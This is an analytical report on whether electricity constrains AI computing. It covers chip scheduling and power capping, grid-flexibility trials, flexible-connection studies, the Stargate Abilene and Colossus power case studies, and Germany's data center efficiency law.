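Better scheduling is the only one of these methods that also helps a developer who cannot get more chips. The inference servers in the earlier example are busy 20% of the time and draw about 36% of their rated power on average. If the operator also used them for other work, such as processing documents overnight, and kept them busy 60% of the time, they would do three times as much work and draw about 68% of their rated power. Electricity use would nearly double, but electricity per unit of work would fall by 37%. The site would need no new chips, and no new grid connection if it already had enough power for its busiest hour.

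Pooling works when some jobs can wait. The operator gives each job a priority, starts background jobs whenever chips are free, and pauses them when users' requests arrive. A training job can save its progress and resume later, so an interruption loses only the work done since the last save. Google's power system also depends on a mix of urgent jobs and jobs that can wait.

A frontier training run is harder to fit into the gaps because it needs thousands of chips at once, linked by a fast network, for weeks. Inference servers that sit idle for a few hours each night in several cities are of little use for this, although they could run smaller experiments or generate training data. Pooling would still help frontier training indirectly if it let a developer serve customers with fewer chips and use the rest for training.

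Developers publish little about how busy their chips are. Wu and colleagues reported savings at Meta, but they did not show how much came from busier servers and how much from better models and chips.

The result from the Meta cluster is narrower and covers scheduling and power together. When a panel is overloaded, Dimmer uses information from the job scheduler to slow small jobs before large ones, because slowing one chip in a large training run holds up all the others. If a large run must give up power, spreading the cut evenly over all its chips slows it less than taking the power from a few. In a test, Meta lowered one panel's limit by 22% and started a demanding, high-priority job on some of its servers for one minute. Dimmer cut the chips running lower-priority jobs to their minimum cap, and those servers' average power fell by about 7%. The chips stayed capped for another six minutes,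 so a brief spike can limit other jobs' power even after it ends.

Dimmer raised throughput by only about 2%, partly because Meta designed the site for pre-training, which keeps chips busy anyway. Meta's scheduler also places jobs without regard to power. It keeps each job's chips close together on the network, and the network's layout does not match that of the power supply. Ardestani and colleagues list a scheduler that accounts for both network and power as an open research problem.

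Better reliability may yield a larger gain, judging by Nvidia's budget. In its example, failures, restarts and saving progress use 10 MW of the 70 MW left after the racks' own losses. Halving that 10 MW would raise the power available for AI work from 60 MW to 65 MW, an 8% gain, without changing any power or cooling equipment.

### Cutting power on request

Grid companies usually plan for a new data center as though it will always draw full power, even during the few hours a year when the grid is most strained. Serving it may require new power lines or generators that take years to build. A data center with flexible load, which can cut its draw during those hours, might connect without waiting for them. A later section covers laws that require this flexibility.

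The first field trial took place in Phoenix in May 2025, on 256 Nvidia A100 chips in a commercial Oracle data center. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how software from the startup Emerald AI sorted jobs into four levels of flexibility. Jobs at the strictest level could not slow down, while those at the others could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their throughput over three to six hours. The software then lowered chips' power caps, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips.

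The local utilities asked for a 25% cut in power lasting three hours on days of high demand, with a gradual start and finish and no surge afterward to catch up. The cluster met these terms on both test days. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limits.

The test conditions were favorable. The researchers had measured in advance how each job responded to lower power, and they tested only fine-tuning, inference and the training of small models. They also labeled most of the training jobs as able to lose half their speed. A developer racing to finish a frontier model might not accept that slowdown, and in the trial, pre-training was more sensitive to mid-range power caps than other work. The software's vendor employs most of the researchers, and its partners employ the rest.

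*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, in which the software no longer had advance information about when jobs would start or finish. The London cluster had 96 newer Nvidia chips and drew 130 kW. Over five days, the grid company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent it 22 requests, some without warning. One simulated the surge in demand when British viewers switch on their kettles during a football broadcast. Another replayed a 2019 power failure that followed a lightning strike, and the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. It also held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. It met all of its more than 200 power targets, and high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed.

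Developers can also move work instead of delaying it. The same group ran identical 60 kW inference clusters in Virginia and Illinois. When they restricted power in Virginia for three hours, software sent about 10% of the traffic to Illinois. The average wait for the first word of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds in Virginia. The requests came from a testing tool, not from customers. Moving the work did not save electricity, because the Illinois cluster drew more power to handle it.

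Both trials were very small. The largest data center in November 2026 had about 8,000 times the power of the London cluster. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a large site would also have to coordinate its cooling and electrical systems, which a test on a few racks does not cover.

### What flexible connections are worth

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), from Duke University, is the best-known estimate of how much new load the grid could add. The researchers used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions that together serve 95% of America's peak load. They assumed that each region's grid could serve no more than its highest summer and winter demand. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted how much of it the region would have to cut to stay below the old peak. From this they calculated how large the new load could be if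 a chosen share of its energy were cut in an average year.

The grid has room because its operators build it for rare peaks. Average demand in these regions is only about 53% of peak demand. The results for three levels of cuts were:

| Share of new load's energy cut | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut deeper than 25% | Hours with a cut deeper than 50% | Average length of a cut |
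|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 35 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 71 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 142 | 43 | 2.5 hours |

Even the smallest figure, 76 GW, is more than three times the average draw of all American data centers in 2024. Colangelo and colleagues cite this research to claim that cuts of about 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW. By the Duke figures, data centers would need deeper cuts to make room for 98 GW: more than a quarter of their power in 71 hours a year and more than half in 22. The trials achieved cuts of up to 40%, so operators would also need batteries or generators in the worst hours. Norris and colleagues count on-site generation as flexibility.

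Norris and colleagues call this a first-order estimate and warn against reading it as the amount that could actually connect. It ignores the limits of power lines, and a new data center could overload its local network even when the region has power to spare. It also ignores how quickly power plants can raise and lower their output. But it leaves out the reserve capacity that grid operators keep above past peaks, which would raise the estimate.

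*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) did include power lines in its analysis of six possible 500 MW sites. All six are in the territory of one utility in PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. Four of the sites faced transmission limits, and all six faced a shortage of generating capacity. The researchers assumed that each data center would accept interruptions to part of its supply and would pay for new generating capacity itself instead of waiting for the utility to secure it.

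On those terms the sites could get grid power in more than 99% of hours and would use their own batteries, generators or load reductions for 40 to 70 hours a year. They would reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than by the usual route. That gain comes largely from the study's assumptions, which were two years for construction and a standard connection and five to seven for major grid upgrades. The modeling adds evidence that a site could operate until the upgrades are finished with so few hours of its own resources. However, a single transmission problem could last from 4 to 16 hours, far longer than the Duke averages and, at the top of the range, longer than any cut in the London trial.

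Flexibility lets a developer start earlier. Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* quotes Jesse Jenkins, a Princeton researcher who worked on the study, as saying "that's a lot of revenue and a lot of compute time." Each chip still does the same work with the same electricity. If a 500 MW site opened three years sooner and ran at full load, it would use about 13 TWh of additional electricity, equal to 7% of what all American data centers consumed in 2024. Three years is far more than the two or three months that a power-limited developer gains from better cooling. But the developer would have used those three years in some other way, perhaps by building elsewhere or burning natural gas on site, so the true gain is the difference between the flexible site and the next best option.

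### Whether the gains add up

Cutting PUE from 1.25 to 1.1 allows 14% more IT power, and MaxLPS allows 35% more Vera Rubin racks with the same IT power. Multiplying these gains gives 53% more racks on the same grid connection. No test has measured that combination, and the methods rely partly on the same spare capacity.

Sharing power between racks works because some of them are quiet while others are busy. Pooling fills those quiet periods with work, so a site that did both well would have less spare power to share than Nvidia found in its tests. Capping chips similarly makes a site's load less flexible. Meta estimates that cutting the first 200 W from a GB200 chip slows it by 5%, and cutting the next 100 W slows it by another 7 percentage points. A cluster that already runs its chips near 1,000 W to fit more of them on the site would therefore lose more computing than one running at full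 power if the grid operator asked for a cut.

Meta's site is the only case here in which engineers applied several of these methods in turn at full scale and reported the gain from each. The first step gave a gain of about 10% and the next two about 2% each, for a total of about 14%. The site was built for pre-training, and an inference site would probably gain more.

The tests measure capacity, not how operators use it. Meta filled its site with chips because it was short of electricity. To do the same with MaxLPS, an operator needs money for up to 39% more racks and a site designed with the floor space, cooling and network connections for them. Nvidia advises customers to build the extra rack positions at the start and fill them as their work shifts from training to inference. A site that keeps training frontier models could leave many of them empty.

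## Case studies: AI data centers short of electricity

Meta filled its site with extra chips because it was short of electricity. Whether efficiency gains mostly add computing or mostly save energy depends on how many frontier developers are short of electricity. Two of the largest AI sites in the United States show what developers do when the grid can't supply them in time.

### Stargate in Abilene

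Stargate is a $500 billion program in which OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank are building data centers for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites with more than 9 GW of planned capacity. The site in Abilene, Texas, is the furthest along. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

The campus needs about 1.2 GW but started with a 200 MW substation, and Crusoe chose not to wait for a larger one. Five months before Stargate's public launch, Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360 MW gas power plant on the site, and Texas approved it six days later, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The most efficient gas plants use their exhaust heat to generate more electricity, but their turbines had lead times of up to seven years,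 so Crusoe bought turbines adapted from aircraft engines. Construction took 13 months, judging from satellite images that Cleanview analyzed. Crusoe says the site draws mainly on the Texas grid and that the turbines will eventually serve as backup.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to May 2024. The first building was running by September 2025 with 103 MW of IT power. Four buildings were running by May 2026 and all eight by November, for a total of 824 MW. Crusoe finished the first two buildings faster than any others Cleanview had measured, but the third and fourth missed their planned date of March 2026 by at least two months. Problems with power and cooling equipment also took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter.

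Electricity may not have caused the later delays. In March 2026 the gas plant looked complete in satellite images, as did the third and fourth buildings, but they were probably not running until May. In July the new 1 GW substation looked complete while workers were still fitting out the last four buildings. Satellite images cannot show whether a substation is carrying its full load, but the timing suggests that construction delayed the site at least as much as power did.

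Facility efficiency contributed little at Abilene. Its 1.2 GW of total power and 824 MW of IT power imply a peak PUE of about 1.46, while Epoch AI assumes about 1.2 for sites run by Google and Amazon. Abilene's cooling system recirculates water instead of evaporating it, which saves local water but uses more electricity. At a PUE of 1.2, the same 1.2 GW would support 1,000 MW of IT power, or 21% more. The record site's power grows by that percentage in just under three months. The comparison is approximate because 1.2 GW is a planned figure and 824 MW an estimate.

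OpenAI intended to expand the campus to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan in March 2026, and Microsoft took over the extra 900 MW. Microsoft's two new buildings will have their own power plant and up to 336 MW of IT power each, according to Converge Digest. The first should open in mid-2027.

### Colossus in Memphis

Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, went further in generating its own power. It built its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory in 122 days, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. When the data center opened in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines to make up the shortfall, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

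Those turbines were mostly a stopgap. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that aerial photographs showed 35 of them at the peak, although the original permit covered 15. By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid. Satellite images suggest that its connection has since grown to 300 MW, and only 12 turbines remain.

Colossus 2 is several times larger and ran for more than a year without any grid power. The local utility studied connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but as of May 2025 xAI had not made a final request. The company built a power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the regulator allows trailer-mounted turbines to run for up to a year without an air permit. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there by July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1,775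 MW.

This got the site running quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing began, and 946 MW in June 2026.

| Site | Main source of electricity | Construction began | IT power reached | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | On-site gas | February 2025 | 946 MW in June 2026 | 15 |
| New Carlisle | Grid | 2024 | 910 MW in March 2026 | About 20 |
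| Abilene | Grid and on-site gas | May 2024 | 824 MW in November 2026 | 29 |

Cleanview argues against on-site generation by noting that the first site to reach a gigawatt of total power was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic and which runs on grid power. But xAI's Colossus 2 started later and took less time. Other developers may not be able to match its speed, because xAI had an existing building and a lenient regulator nearby.

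In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the turbines, which its lawyers described as an unpermitted power plant. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, and the Justice Department sided with the company. In July SpaceXAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).

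Grid power arrived at the end of November, 21 months after land clearing began. Musk said a 500-kilovolt connection would add almost 1 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) noted that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the public utility that runs the regional grid, had given no figure of its own. On December 2 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026) that TVA had confirmed the connection.

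Efficiency could soon matter more at Colossus 2 than it has so far. Mississippi has issued a permit, which environmental lawyers have appealed, for 41 permanent generators with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW. If the company installs them all and the grid supplies 1 GW, the site will have about 2.2 GW once the temporary turbines are gone. Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW of IT power in early 2027, which would require about 2.1 GW at a peak PUE of 1.4. Lowering the PUE to 1.2 would free about 300 MW, and the company would almost certainly use it, given Musk's plans. In late October he announced two more data centers at Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

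The choice of chips made a larger difference than cooling at these sites. Abilene has the computing capacity of about 1.02 million H100s, and New Carlisle had about 690,000 in March 2026 with 10% more IT power, because Amazon equipped it with its own Trainium2 chips. Abilene therefore does about 60% more computing per megawatt of IT power. Even after allowing for its worse cooling, it does about a third more per megawatt of total power. (Epoch AI's page on Colossus 2 puts that site at 1.1 million H100s, below the 1.5 million in its dashboard, which would make it about as efficient as Abilene.)

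### Why connecting takes longer than generating

Crusoe built a gas plant in 13 months, and xAI installed hundreds of megawatts of turbines in less time. Connecting to the grid often takes much longer, even where there is enough electricity for most of the year.

According to Works in Progress, when a developer asks to connect a new power plant, the grid operator simulates the grid at its annual peak with the plant attached. If any line or transformer would overload, the operator estimates the cost of upgrading it and the developer decides whether to go ahead. A further study works out the physical connection, and the two sides sign an agreement before the utility starts building the upgrades. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months. The median wait for a connection rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023.

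Grid operators take connection requests in order and charge little for them, so developers submit many that they do not expect to pursue, often for the same project in several places. Since 2000, developers have withdrawn 72% of their requests. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for may not be built, and the operator has to repeat its studies of the projects behind it in the queue. A repeated study raised one wind farm's share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

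Data centers wait in a separate queue with a similar problem. In October 2025, data centers had requested 143.5 GW of connections to the main Texas grid, whose highest demand ever was 85.9 GW. Cleanview reports that waits in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, have grown from two years to as many as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped accepting requests.

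Grids have a lot of spare capacity outside the peak, so power plants are not always the limit. Works in Progress calculates that 42% of Texas's capacity went unused for half of 2024, and the Duke University estimate of 76 GW for flexible loads relies on the same kind of spare capacity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that there is none to spare. American generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of that is wind and solar. PJM, the eastern grid operator, counts only 34% of a wind farm's capacity and 13% of a solar farm's toward meeting peak demand, compared with 84% for coal. Measured this way, national capacity has been flat or falling, and each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region.

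Both accounts can be right because they describe different hours. A data center that needs full power even in the hour of the year when the grid is most strained requires a new power plant, which must also get through the connection queue. One that can cut its draw in that hour mostly needs permission to connect. But generation is also becoming a constraint. PJM failed to buy enough future capacity in 2025, and the Texas grid operator forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. CSIS estimates that a gas plant is unlikely to open before 2030 if its developer orders turbines now.

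### The dispute over the binding constraint

CSIS considers electricity the tightest constraint on American computing, ahead of chips. It argues that the largest cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already own and care far more about how soon they can get electricity than about its price. Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects every future data center to be limited by power, and Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build larger training clusters if it could get the energy.

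The prices developers are willing to pay support this view. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips. In November 2026, Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). Oracle has run a data center near Salt Lake City for more than a year on natural gas delivered by truck, which costs about four times as much as pipeline gas (Nexithon Technologies, 2026, *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline*).

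The same purchases also support Ostrovsky's argument that a company prepared to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Anthropic's deal works out at $2 million per megawatt. At that price, a site with a peak PUE of 1.4 would need $2.8 million of generators for each megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's estimate of Abilene's cost implies about $38 million per megawatt, so the generators would add about 7% to the cost, before fuel and installation. Crusoe's extra cost is larger, at $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt. But Cleanview estimates that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year, so on-site power that opens a site a year early roughly pays for itself in revenue. After operating costs, it would have to open the site more than a year early, but seven-year waits are easily long enough to allow that.

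There is also little direct evidence that chips are piling up unused. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to put new hardware into service in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This suggests that CSIS's description of chips sitting without power did not fit the whole industry by late 2025. Power could still be short, though, because a company that expects to lack electricity can order fewer chips.

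Chip production takes longer to expand than power supply. An Epoch AI essay on lead times estimates that developers need one to two years for an ordinary data center, two to three for a very large one with its own power plant, and four to five for a new chip factory. Lead times grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power. If the essay is right, generators can relieve an electricity shortage well before new factories can relieve a chip shortage, and the main constraint will shift from electricity toward chips as developers grow.

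The 100% rebound assumes a fixed power limit, but a developer that can order more generators can use an efficiency gain either to run more chips or to order fewer generators. If on-site electricity cost three times as much as American grid power, it would make up about a fifth of the cost of computing, so a developer with a fixed budget would have a rebound of around 20%. Because generators take months to arrive, efficiency adds computing at first and later reduces spending on power equipment. The 100% figure is therefore a good description of an existing site over the next year or so, but not of a developer planning for 2029.

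On-site power can also face bottlenecks. Stargate's site in New Mexico, Project Jupiter, is to run on 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which need natural gas. State officials blocked the pipeline, and its expected completion slipped from August 2026 to February 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the whole project could be one to two years late, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). By contrast, in November Texas approved 620 gas engines with 2,582 MW of capacity for OpenAI's Shackelford County campus, more than three times what an earlier permit allowed. Texas has now permitted about 26 GW of on-site gas capacity for data centers, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...*.

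### Money and permission in late 2026

Financing has become a more plausible binding constraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or 2% of GDP. Epoch AI estimates that if frontier developers' share of the world's chips stops growing, quadrupling their computing each year would require AI investment to more than double annually. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

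Investors have grown more cautious. The Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted toward technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, 2026, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. A loss of funding would probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic before Google or Meta, which can pay for much of their building from profits. Even so, building already takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies.

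Frontier developers did not appear to be out of money in the autumn. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its June share offering, and news of Anthropic's generator deal came three days after the sell-off. But if funding became the limit, better cooling would add almost no computing.

Developers also need permission to build, which Vincent (2026), in *AI Infrastructure's Next Phase*, lists with capital and power among the industry's main concerns. Voters in several places rejected data center projects on November 3, according to Harress. Texas stopped approving permits for data centers' gas plants for two months before resuming in November. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to pause all data center permits until the state sets new rules. More efficient cooling might make a project easier to approve by reducing the number of turbines it needs, but water-saving designs like Abilene's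 increase that number.

### Companies, regions and China

One AI company can be short of electricity while another has computing capacity to rent out. In May 2026 Anthropic, which was short of computing capacity that already had power, agreed to pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month for the use of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI evidently preferred the income to using all of its capacity for its own Grok models. Renting lets a developer get around a local power shortage without adding new power connections, provided that another company has capacity to rent.

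Of Stargate's seven sites, those in Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio will use the grid, while most of the Texas and New Mexico sites will generate their own power. Epoch AI expects the large Wisconsin and Michigan sites to be finished in late 2028, the same time as the on-site gas projects, although work in Wisconsin began two quarters later than in Shackelford County, Texas. These projections suggest that relying on the grid adds little delay where a utility has spare capacity.

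Electricity appears to be much less of a problem in China. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there considered energy supply a "solved problem". That is one visitor's impression, but government planning is consistent with it. Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America's hidden arms race with China* describes a program, begun in 2022, to place data centers in western provinces, where power is plentiful and the cooler climate reduces the need for cooling.

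American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips since 2022. A Chinese developer with spare electricity and too few chips would save electricity by lowering its PUE but gain no computing power. The United States dominates the buildout, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so China's abundant electricity has not been enough to put it ahead.

### How much freed capacity reaches frontier training

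OpenAI uses the whole Abilene site, so an efficiency gain there goes to OpenAI. Most of an industry-wide gain would go to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. The total is probably still under half with the frontier divisions of Google and Meta included. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image generators and other workloads. These shares are tentative, since Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips.

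Suppose better facilities add 10% to the computing of every AI data center, with enough chips to fill the space. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI hold 25% of the total and each operator keeps its own gain, the three companies' computing rises by 10%. If they rent all the added computing, theirs rises by 40%. The result should be nearer 10%. Epoch AI estimates that the world's working total rose by around 11 million H100 equivalents in 2025 and that OpenAI added about 1.3 million, roughly an eighth of the growth.

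That fraction is likely to increase. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. If the two largest independent developers started with 20% of the world's computing and kept outgrowing it by the same ratio, they would have about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. Efficiency gains anywhere in the industry would then mostly become frontier computing.

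Electricity saved outside AI is less likely to reach frontier developers. The average American data center has a much higher PUE than the average AI facility, so older sites have the most to save. When an older site uses less power, the utility can offer the spare capacity to the next customer in the queue, which might be a battery factory. Small amounts of power scattered across many places are also hard to use for training, although Ostrovsky notes that developers could link distant sites with fiber-optic cable.

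Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. The split between research and serving customers is less clear and changes with demand. If each used half of a developer's computing, final training runs would use less than an eighth.

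A developer in that position could double its largest training run by moving an eighth of its computing from other work, without any gain in efficiency. The Epoch AI essay on lead times similarly argues that developers could keep increasing training computing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share, even if their total grew more slowly. The size of the largest run therefore depends more on how a developer divides its computing than on a change of a few points in PUE. Extra capacity is more valuable for experiments, which use most of the research budget and lead to better algorithms, so that later training runs need less computing.

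## Efficiency rules in practice

Several governments already regulate data center efficiency, and their experience could show whether such rules slow AI. A useful natural experiment needs a limit strict enough to change what companies build, and comparable sites that the limit doesn't cover. Germany comes closest to meeting these conditions because its law sets PUE limits that take effect on specific dates. But the first limit took effect only in July 2026, so there is much more to learn from the design of the rules than from their results.

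### Germany's Energy Efficiency Act

Germany adopted its Energy Efficiency Act in November 2023. Lawmakers adjusted its scope and its exemptions for data centers before passing it, according to a Bundestag committee report. The strict requirements apply to data centers with a connected load of at least 300 kW, according to a guide for operators by the industry association Bitkom (2024). Sites that open from July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2, while older ones must meet a looser limit from July 2027, which tightens in 2030.

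In June 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to relax the Act. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) aims to cut German rules back to the minimum that European Union law requires. The government expects the bill to save businesses about €760 million a year, plus a one-time €2.9 billion, but those figures cover the whole economy, not just data centers.

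| Data centers affected | PUE limit in the 2023 Act | PUE limit in the 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Opened before July 2026, from July 2027 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Opened before July 2026, from July 2030 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Opened from July 2026 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The bill keeps the limit of 1.2 but gives new sites four years after opening to reach it. It also covers only sites with at least 500 kW of installed IT equipment, which exempts more small sites. Burtscher (2026), who criticizes the bill in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, expected the Bundestag to pass it in November. Greenpeace's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* called an earlier draft a deep erosion of the law's ambition. Industry groups thought the cabinet's version was still too strict.

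Part of the dispute is over how to measure PUE. The ministry's draft would have judged new sites by their design PUE. Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, objected that the draft's data center provisions were a step backward and partly created the wrong incentives. The cabinet's bill uses the measured annual average instead, a requirement that the law firm Gleiss Lutz calls difficult for many operators to meet in *Data centre update*.

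The choice matters partly because new data centers fill up gradually. Suppose a site has room for 100 MW of IT power and needs 18 MW of overhead when full, half of it fixed and half rising with the load. Its design PUE is 1.18, which is within the limit. When the servers draw only 30 MW, the overhead is still 11.7 MW and the measured PUE is 1.39. The site meets the limit only once its IT load passes about 82 MW. Its operator could comply by redesigning the cooling or by installing more servers, and the four-year grace period allows time for the latter.

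Enforcement of the bill's PUE limits looks weak. Breaking them is an offense, but the spot checks the bill assigns to a federal agency cover energy management systems, savings plans and reporting, not the limits themselves.

### Whether the German limit is strict

The limit of 1.2 is close to ordinary practice for a large new site. Öko-Institut told the Bundestag in 2023 that new large data centers routinely achieved 1.3 or better and that one in Belgium averaged 1.09. European data centers above 10 MW average about 1.21, according to a report for the European Commission that *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* cites. American facilities with AI equipment average 1.145, and Nvidia gives 1.1 for its Vera Rubin systems.

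A developer that would have built to a PUE of 1.3 gains 8% more computing from the same power by building to 1.2. That equals about five weeks of growth at the record site's rate. For a developer that would have reached 1.21 anyway, the gain equals less than four days of growth. Compliance is due only four years after opening, so the rule itself gives little reason for delay unless permitting authorities require proof beforehand.

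Even those gains assume that the peak PUE falls along with the annual average, which the German rule does not require. A site that ran at 1.15 for the eight cooler months and 1.3 for the four warmest would average 1.2 and comply, but on a hot afternoon it could power no more chips than a site that ran at 1.3 all year. A rule on the annual average can save electricity without adding computing, because the savings come in months when the site already had power to spare.

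The limits for older sites affect a different group. According to a German environment agency analysis reported by Burtscher, about a third of German data centers already meet the law's future PUE requirements. Another third of those that reported individually have a PUE above 1.5. These sites have the most waste to cut, but a frontier developer is unlikely to use them. The relaxed 2027 limit of 1.6 is also above the national average, which the federal government put at 1.43 in a 2026 answer to the Bundestag.

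The requirement to reuse waste heat may be harder to meet than the PUE limit. Under the bill, a site that opens now has to reuse at least 10% of its energy, rising to 15% for sites opening from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. Existing German data centers reuse just under 3%. In principle, the requirement would push new sites toward towns with heating networks, but the bill waives it where a connection is not technically and economically reasonable, or where the network's operator does not accept an offer of heat at cost within six months. A data center operator who prefers a remote site with a good grid connection can therefore probably still build there.

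### What has happened in Germany so far

Germany's average PUE was 1.57 in 2021, according to Öko-Institut, so the government's figure of 1.43 is a substantial improvement. The worldwide survey average fell only from 1.57 to 1.52 over the same period. None of the Act's limits for existing sites has taken effect yet, but operators may have started preparing early. The German figures may also come from different samples or methods, and a few large, efficient new sites could lower the national average without any old site improving.

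The law also has not visibly discouraged plans to build. According to Burtscher, the government's data center strategy aims to raise Germany's IT power from about 2 GW to more than 4 GW by 2030 and to quadruple the part used for AI.

Industry groups warn that investors could go elsewhere. eco (2026), an association of internet companies, warned that the bill's PUE limit of 1.2 could deter investment in Germany. Bitkom (2026) welcomed some of the changes but wanted much more relief, and its warning that investment could move abroad also covered grid connections and permits. Both groups speak for companies that would benefit from looser rules. Their warnings could still be right, but a higher PUE limit would not address German industry's complaints about electricity supply and permitting.

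One way to test the prediction is to compare the number of data centers that opened before and after July 1, 2026. Those that opened earlier face the limits for existing sites, while later ones have to reach 1.2. If the stricter limit were costly, operators would have hurried to open before the deadline, and openings would have dropped afterward. Researchers could also compare new capacity in Germany with capacity in neighboring countries. No published study appears to have made either comparison or measured the Act's effect on AI development.

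That effect is likely to be small whatever its direction, because Germany is a small part of frontier scaling. The country's data centers have about 2 GW of IT power in total, roughly twice that of Anthropic's New Carlisle site. Quadrupling Germany's AI capacity by 2030 would mean growth of about 41% a year, while the power of the largest site grows 130% a year. A frontier developer that found the German rule too expensive could build in another country without changing its plans much.

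### The European reporting scheme

The European Union (EU) has so far required data centers to disclose their efficiency without setting minimum standards for it. Its revised Energy Efficiency Directive took effect in October 2023, and member states had until October 2025 to write it into national law. Germany missed that deadline and faces infringement proceedings from the European Commission. EU rules require data centers to report their PUE, water use, heat reuse and share of renewable energy, according to *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), a study by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and security databases. eu-LISA expects the reports to lead to performance ratings and minimum standards.

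EU efficiency ratings for data centers will come before binding minimum standards. Burtscher describes a planned label that would grade data centers from A to G on energy efficiency and report their water use, though operators could choose whether to display it. The law firm GÖRG writes in *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026) that binding minimum standards are unlikely before a study ends in late 2028. Germany's PUE limits therefore go beyond what the EU requires, and the government kept them, in looser form, in a bill meant to remove such additions to EU rules.

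Disclosure can change behavior if customers use it to choose between providers. The German bill makes that harder by deleting the operators' duty to tell customers how much energy they use each year. Öko-Institut had objected to the deletion because this information lets companies compete on efficiency. Unless operators consent, the bill also lets the government publish their data only in aggregated and anonymous form, although researchers could still get access.

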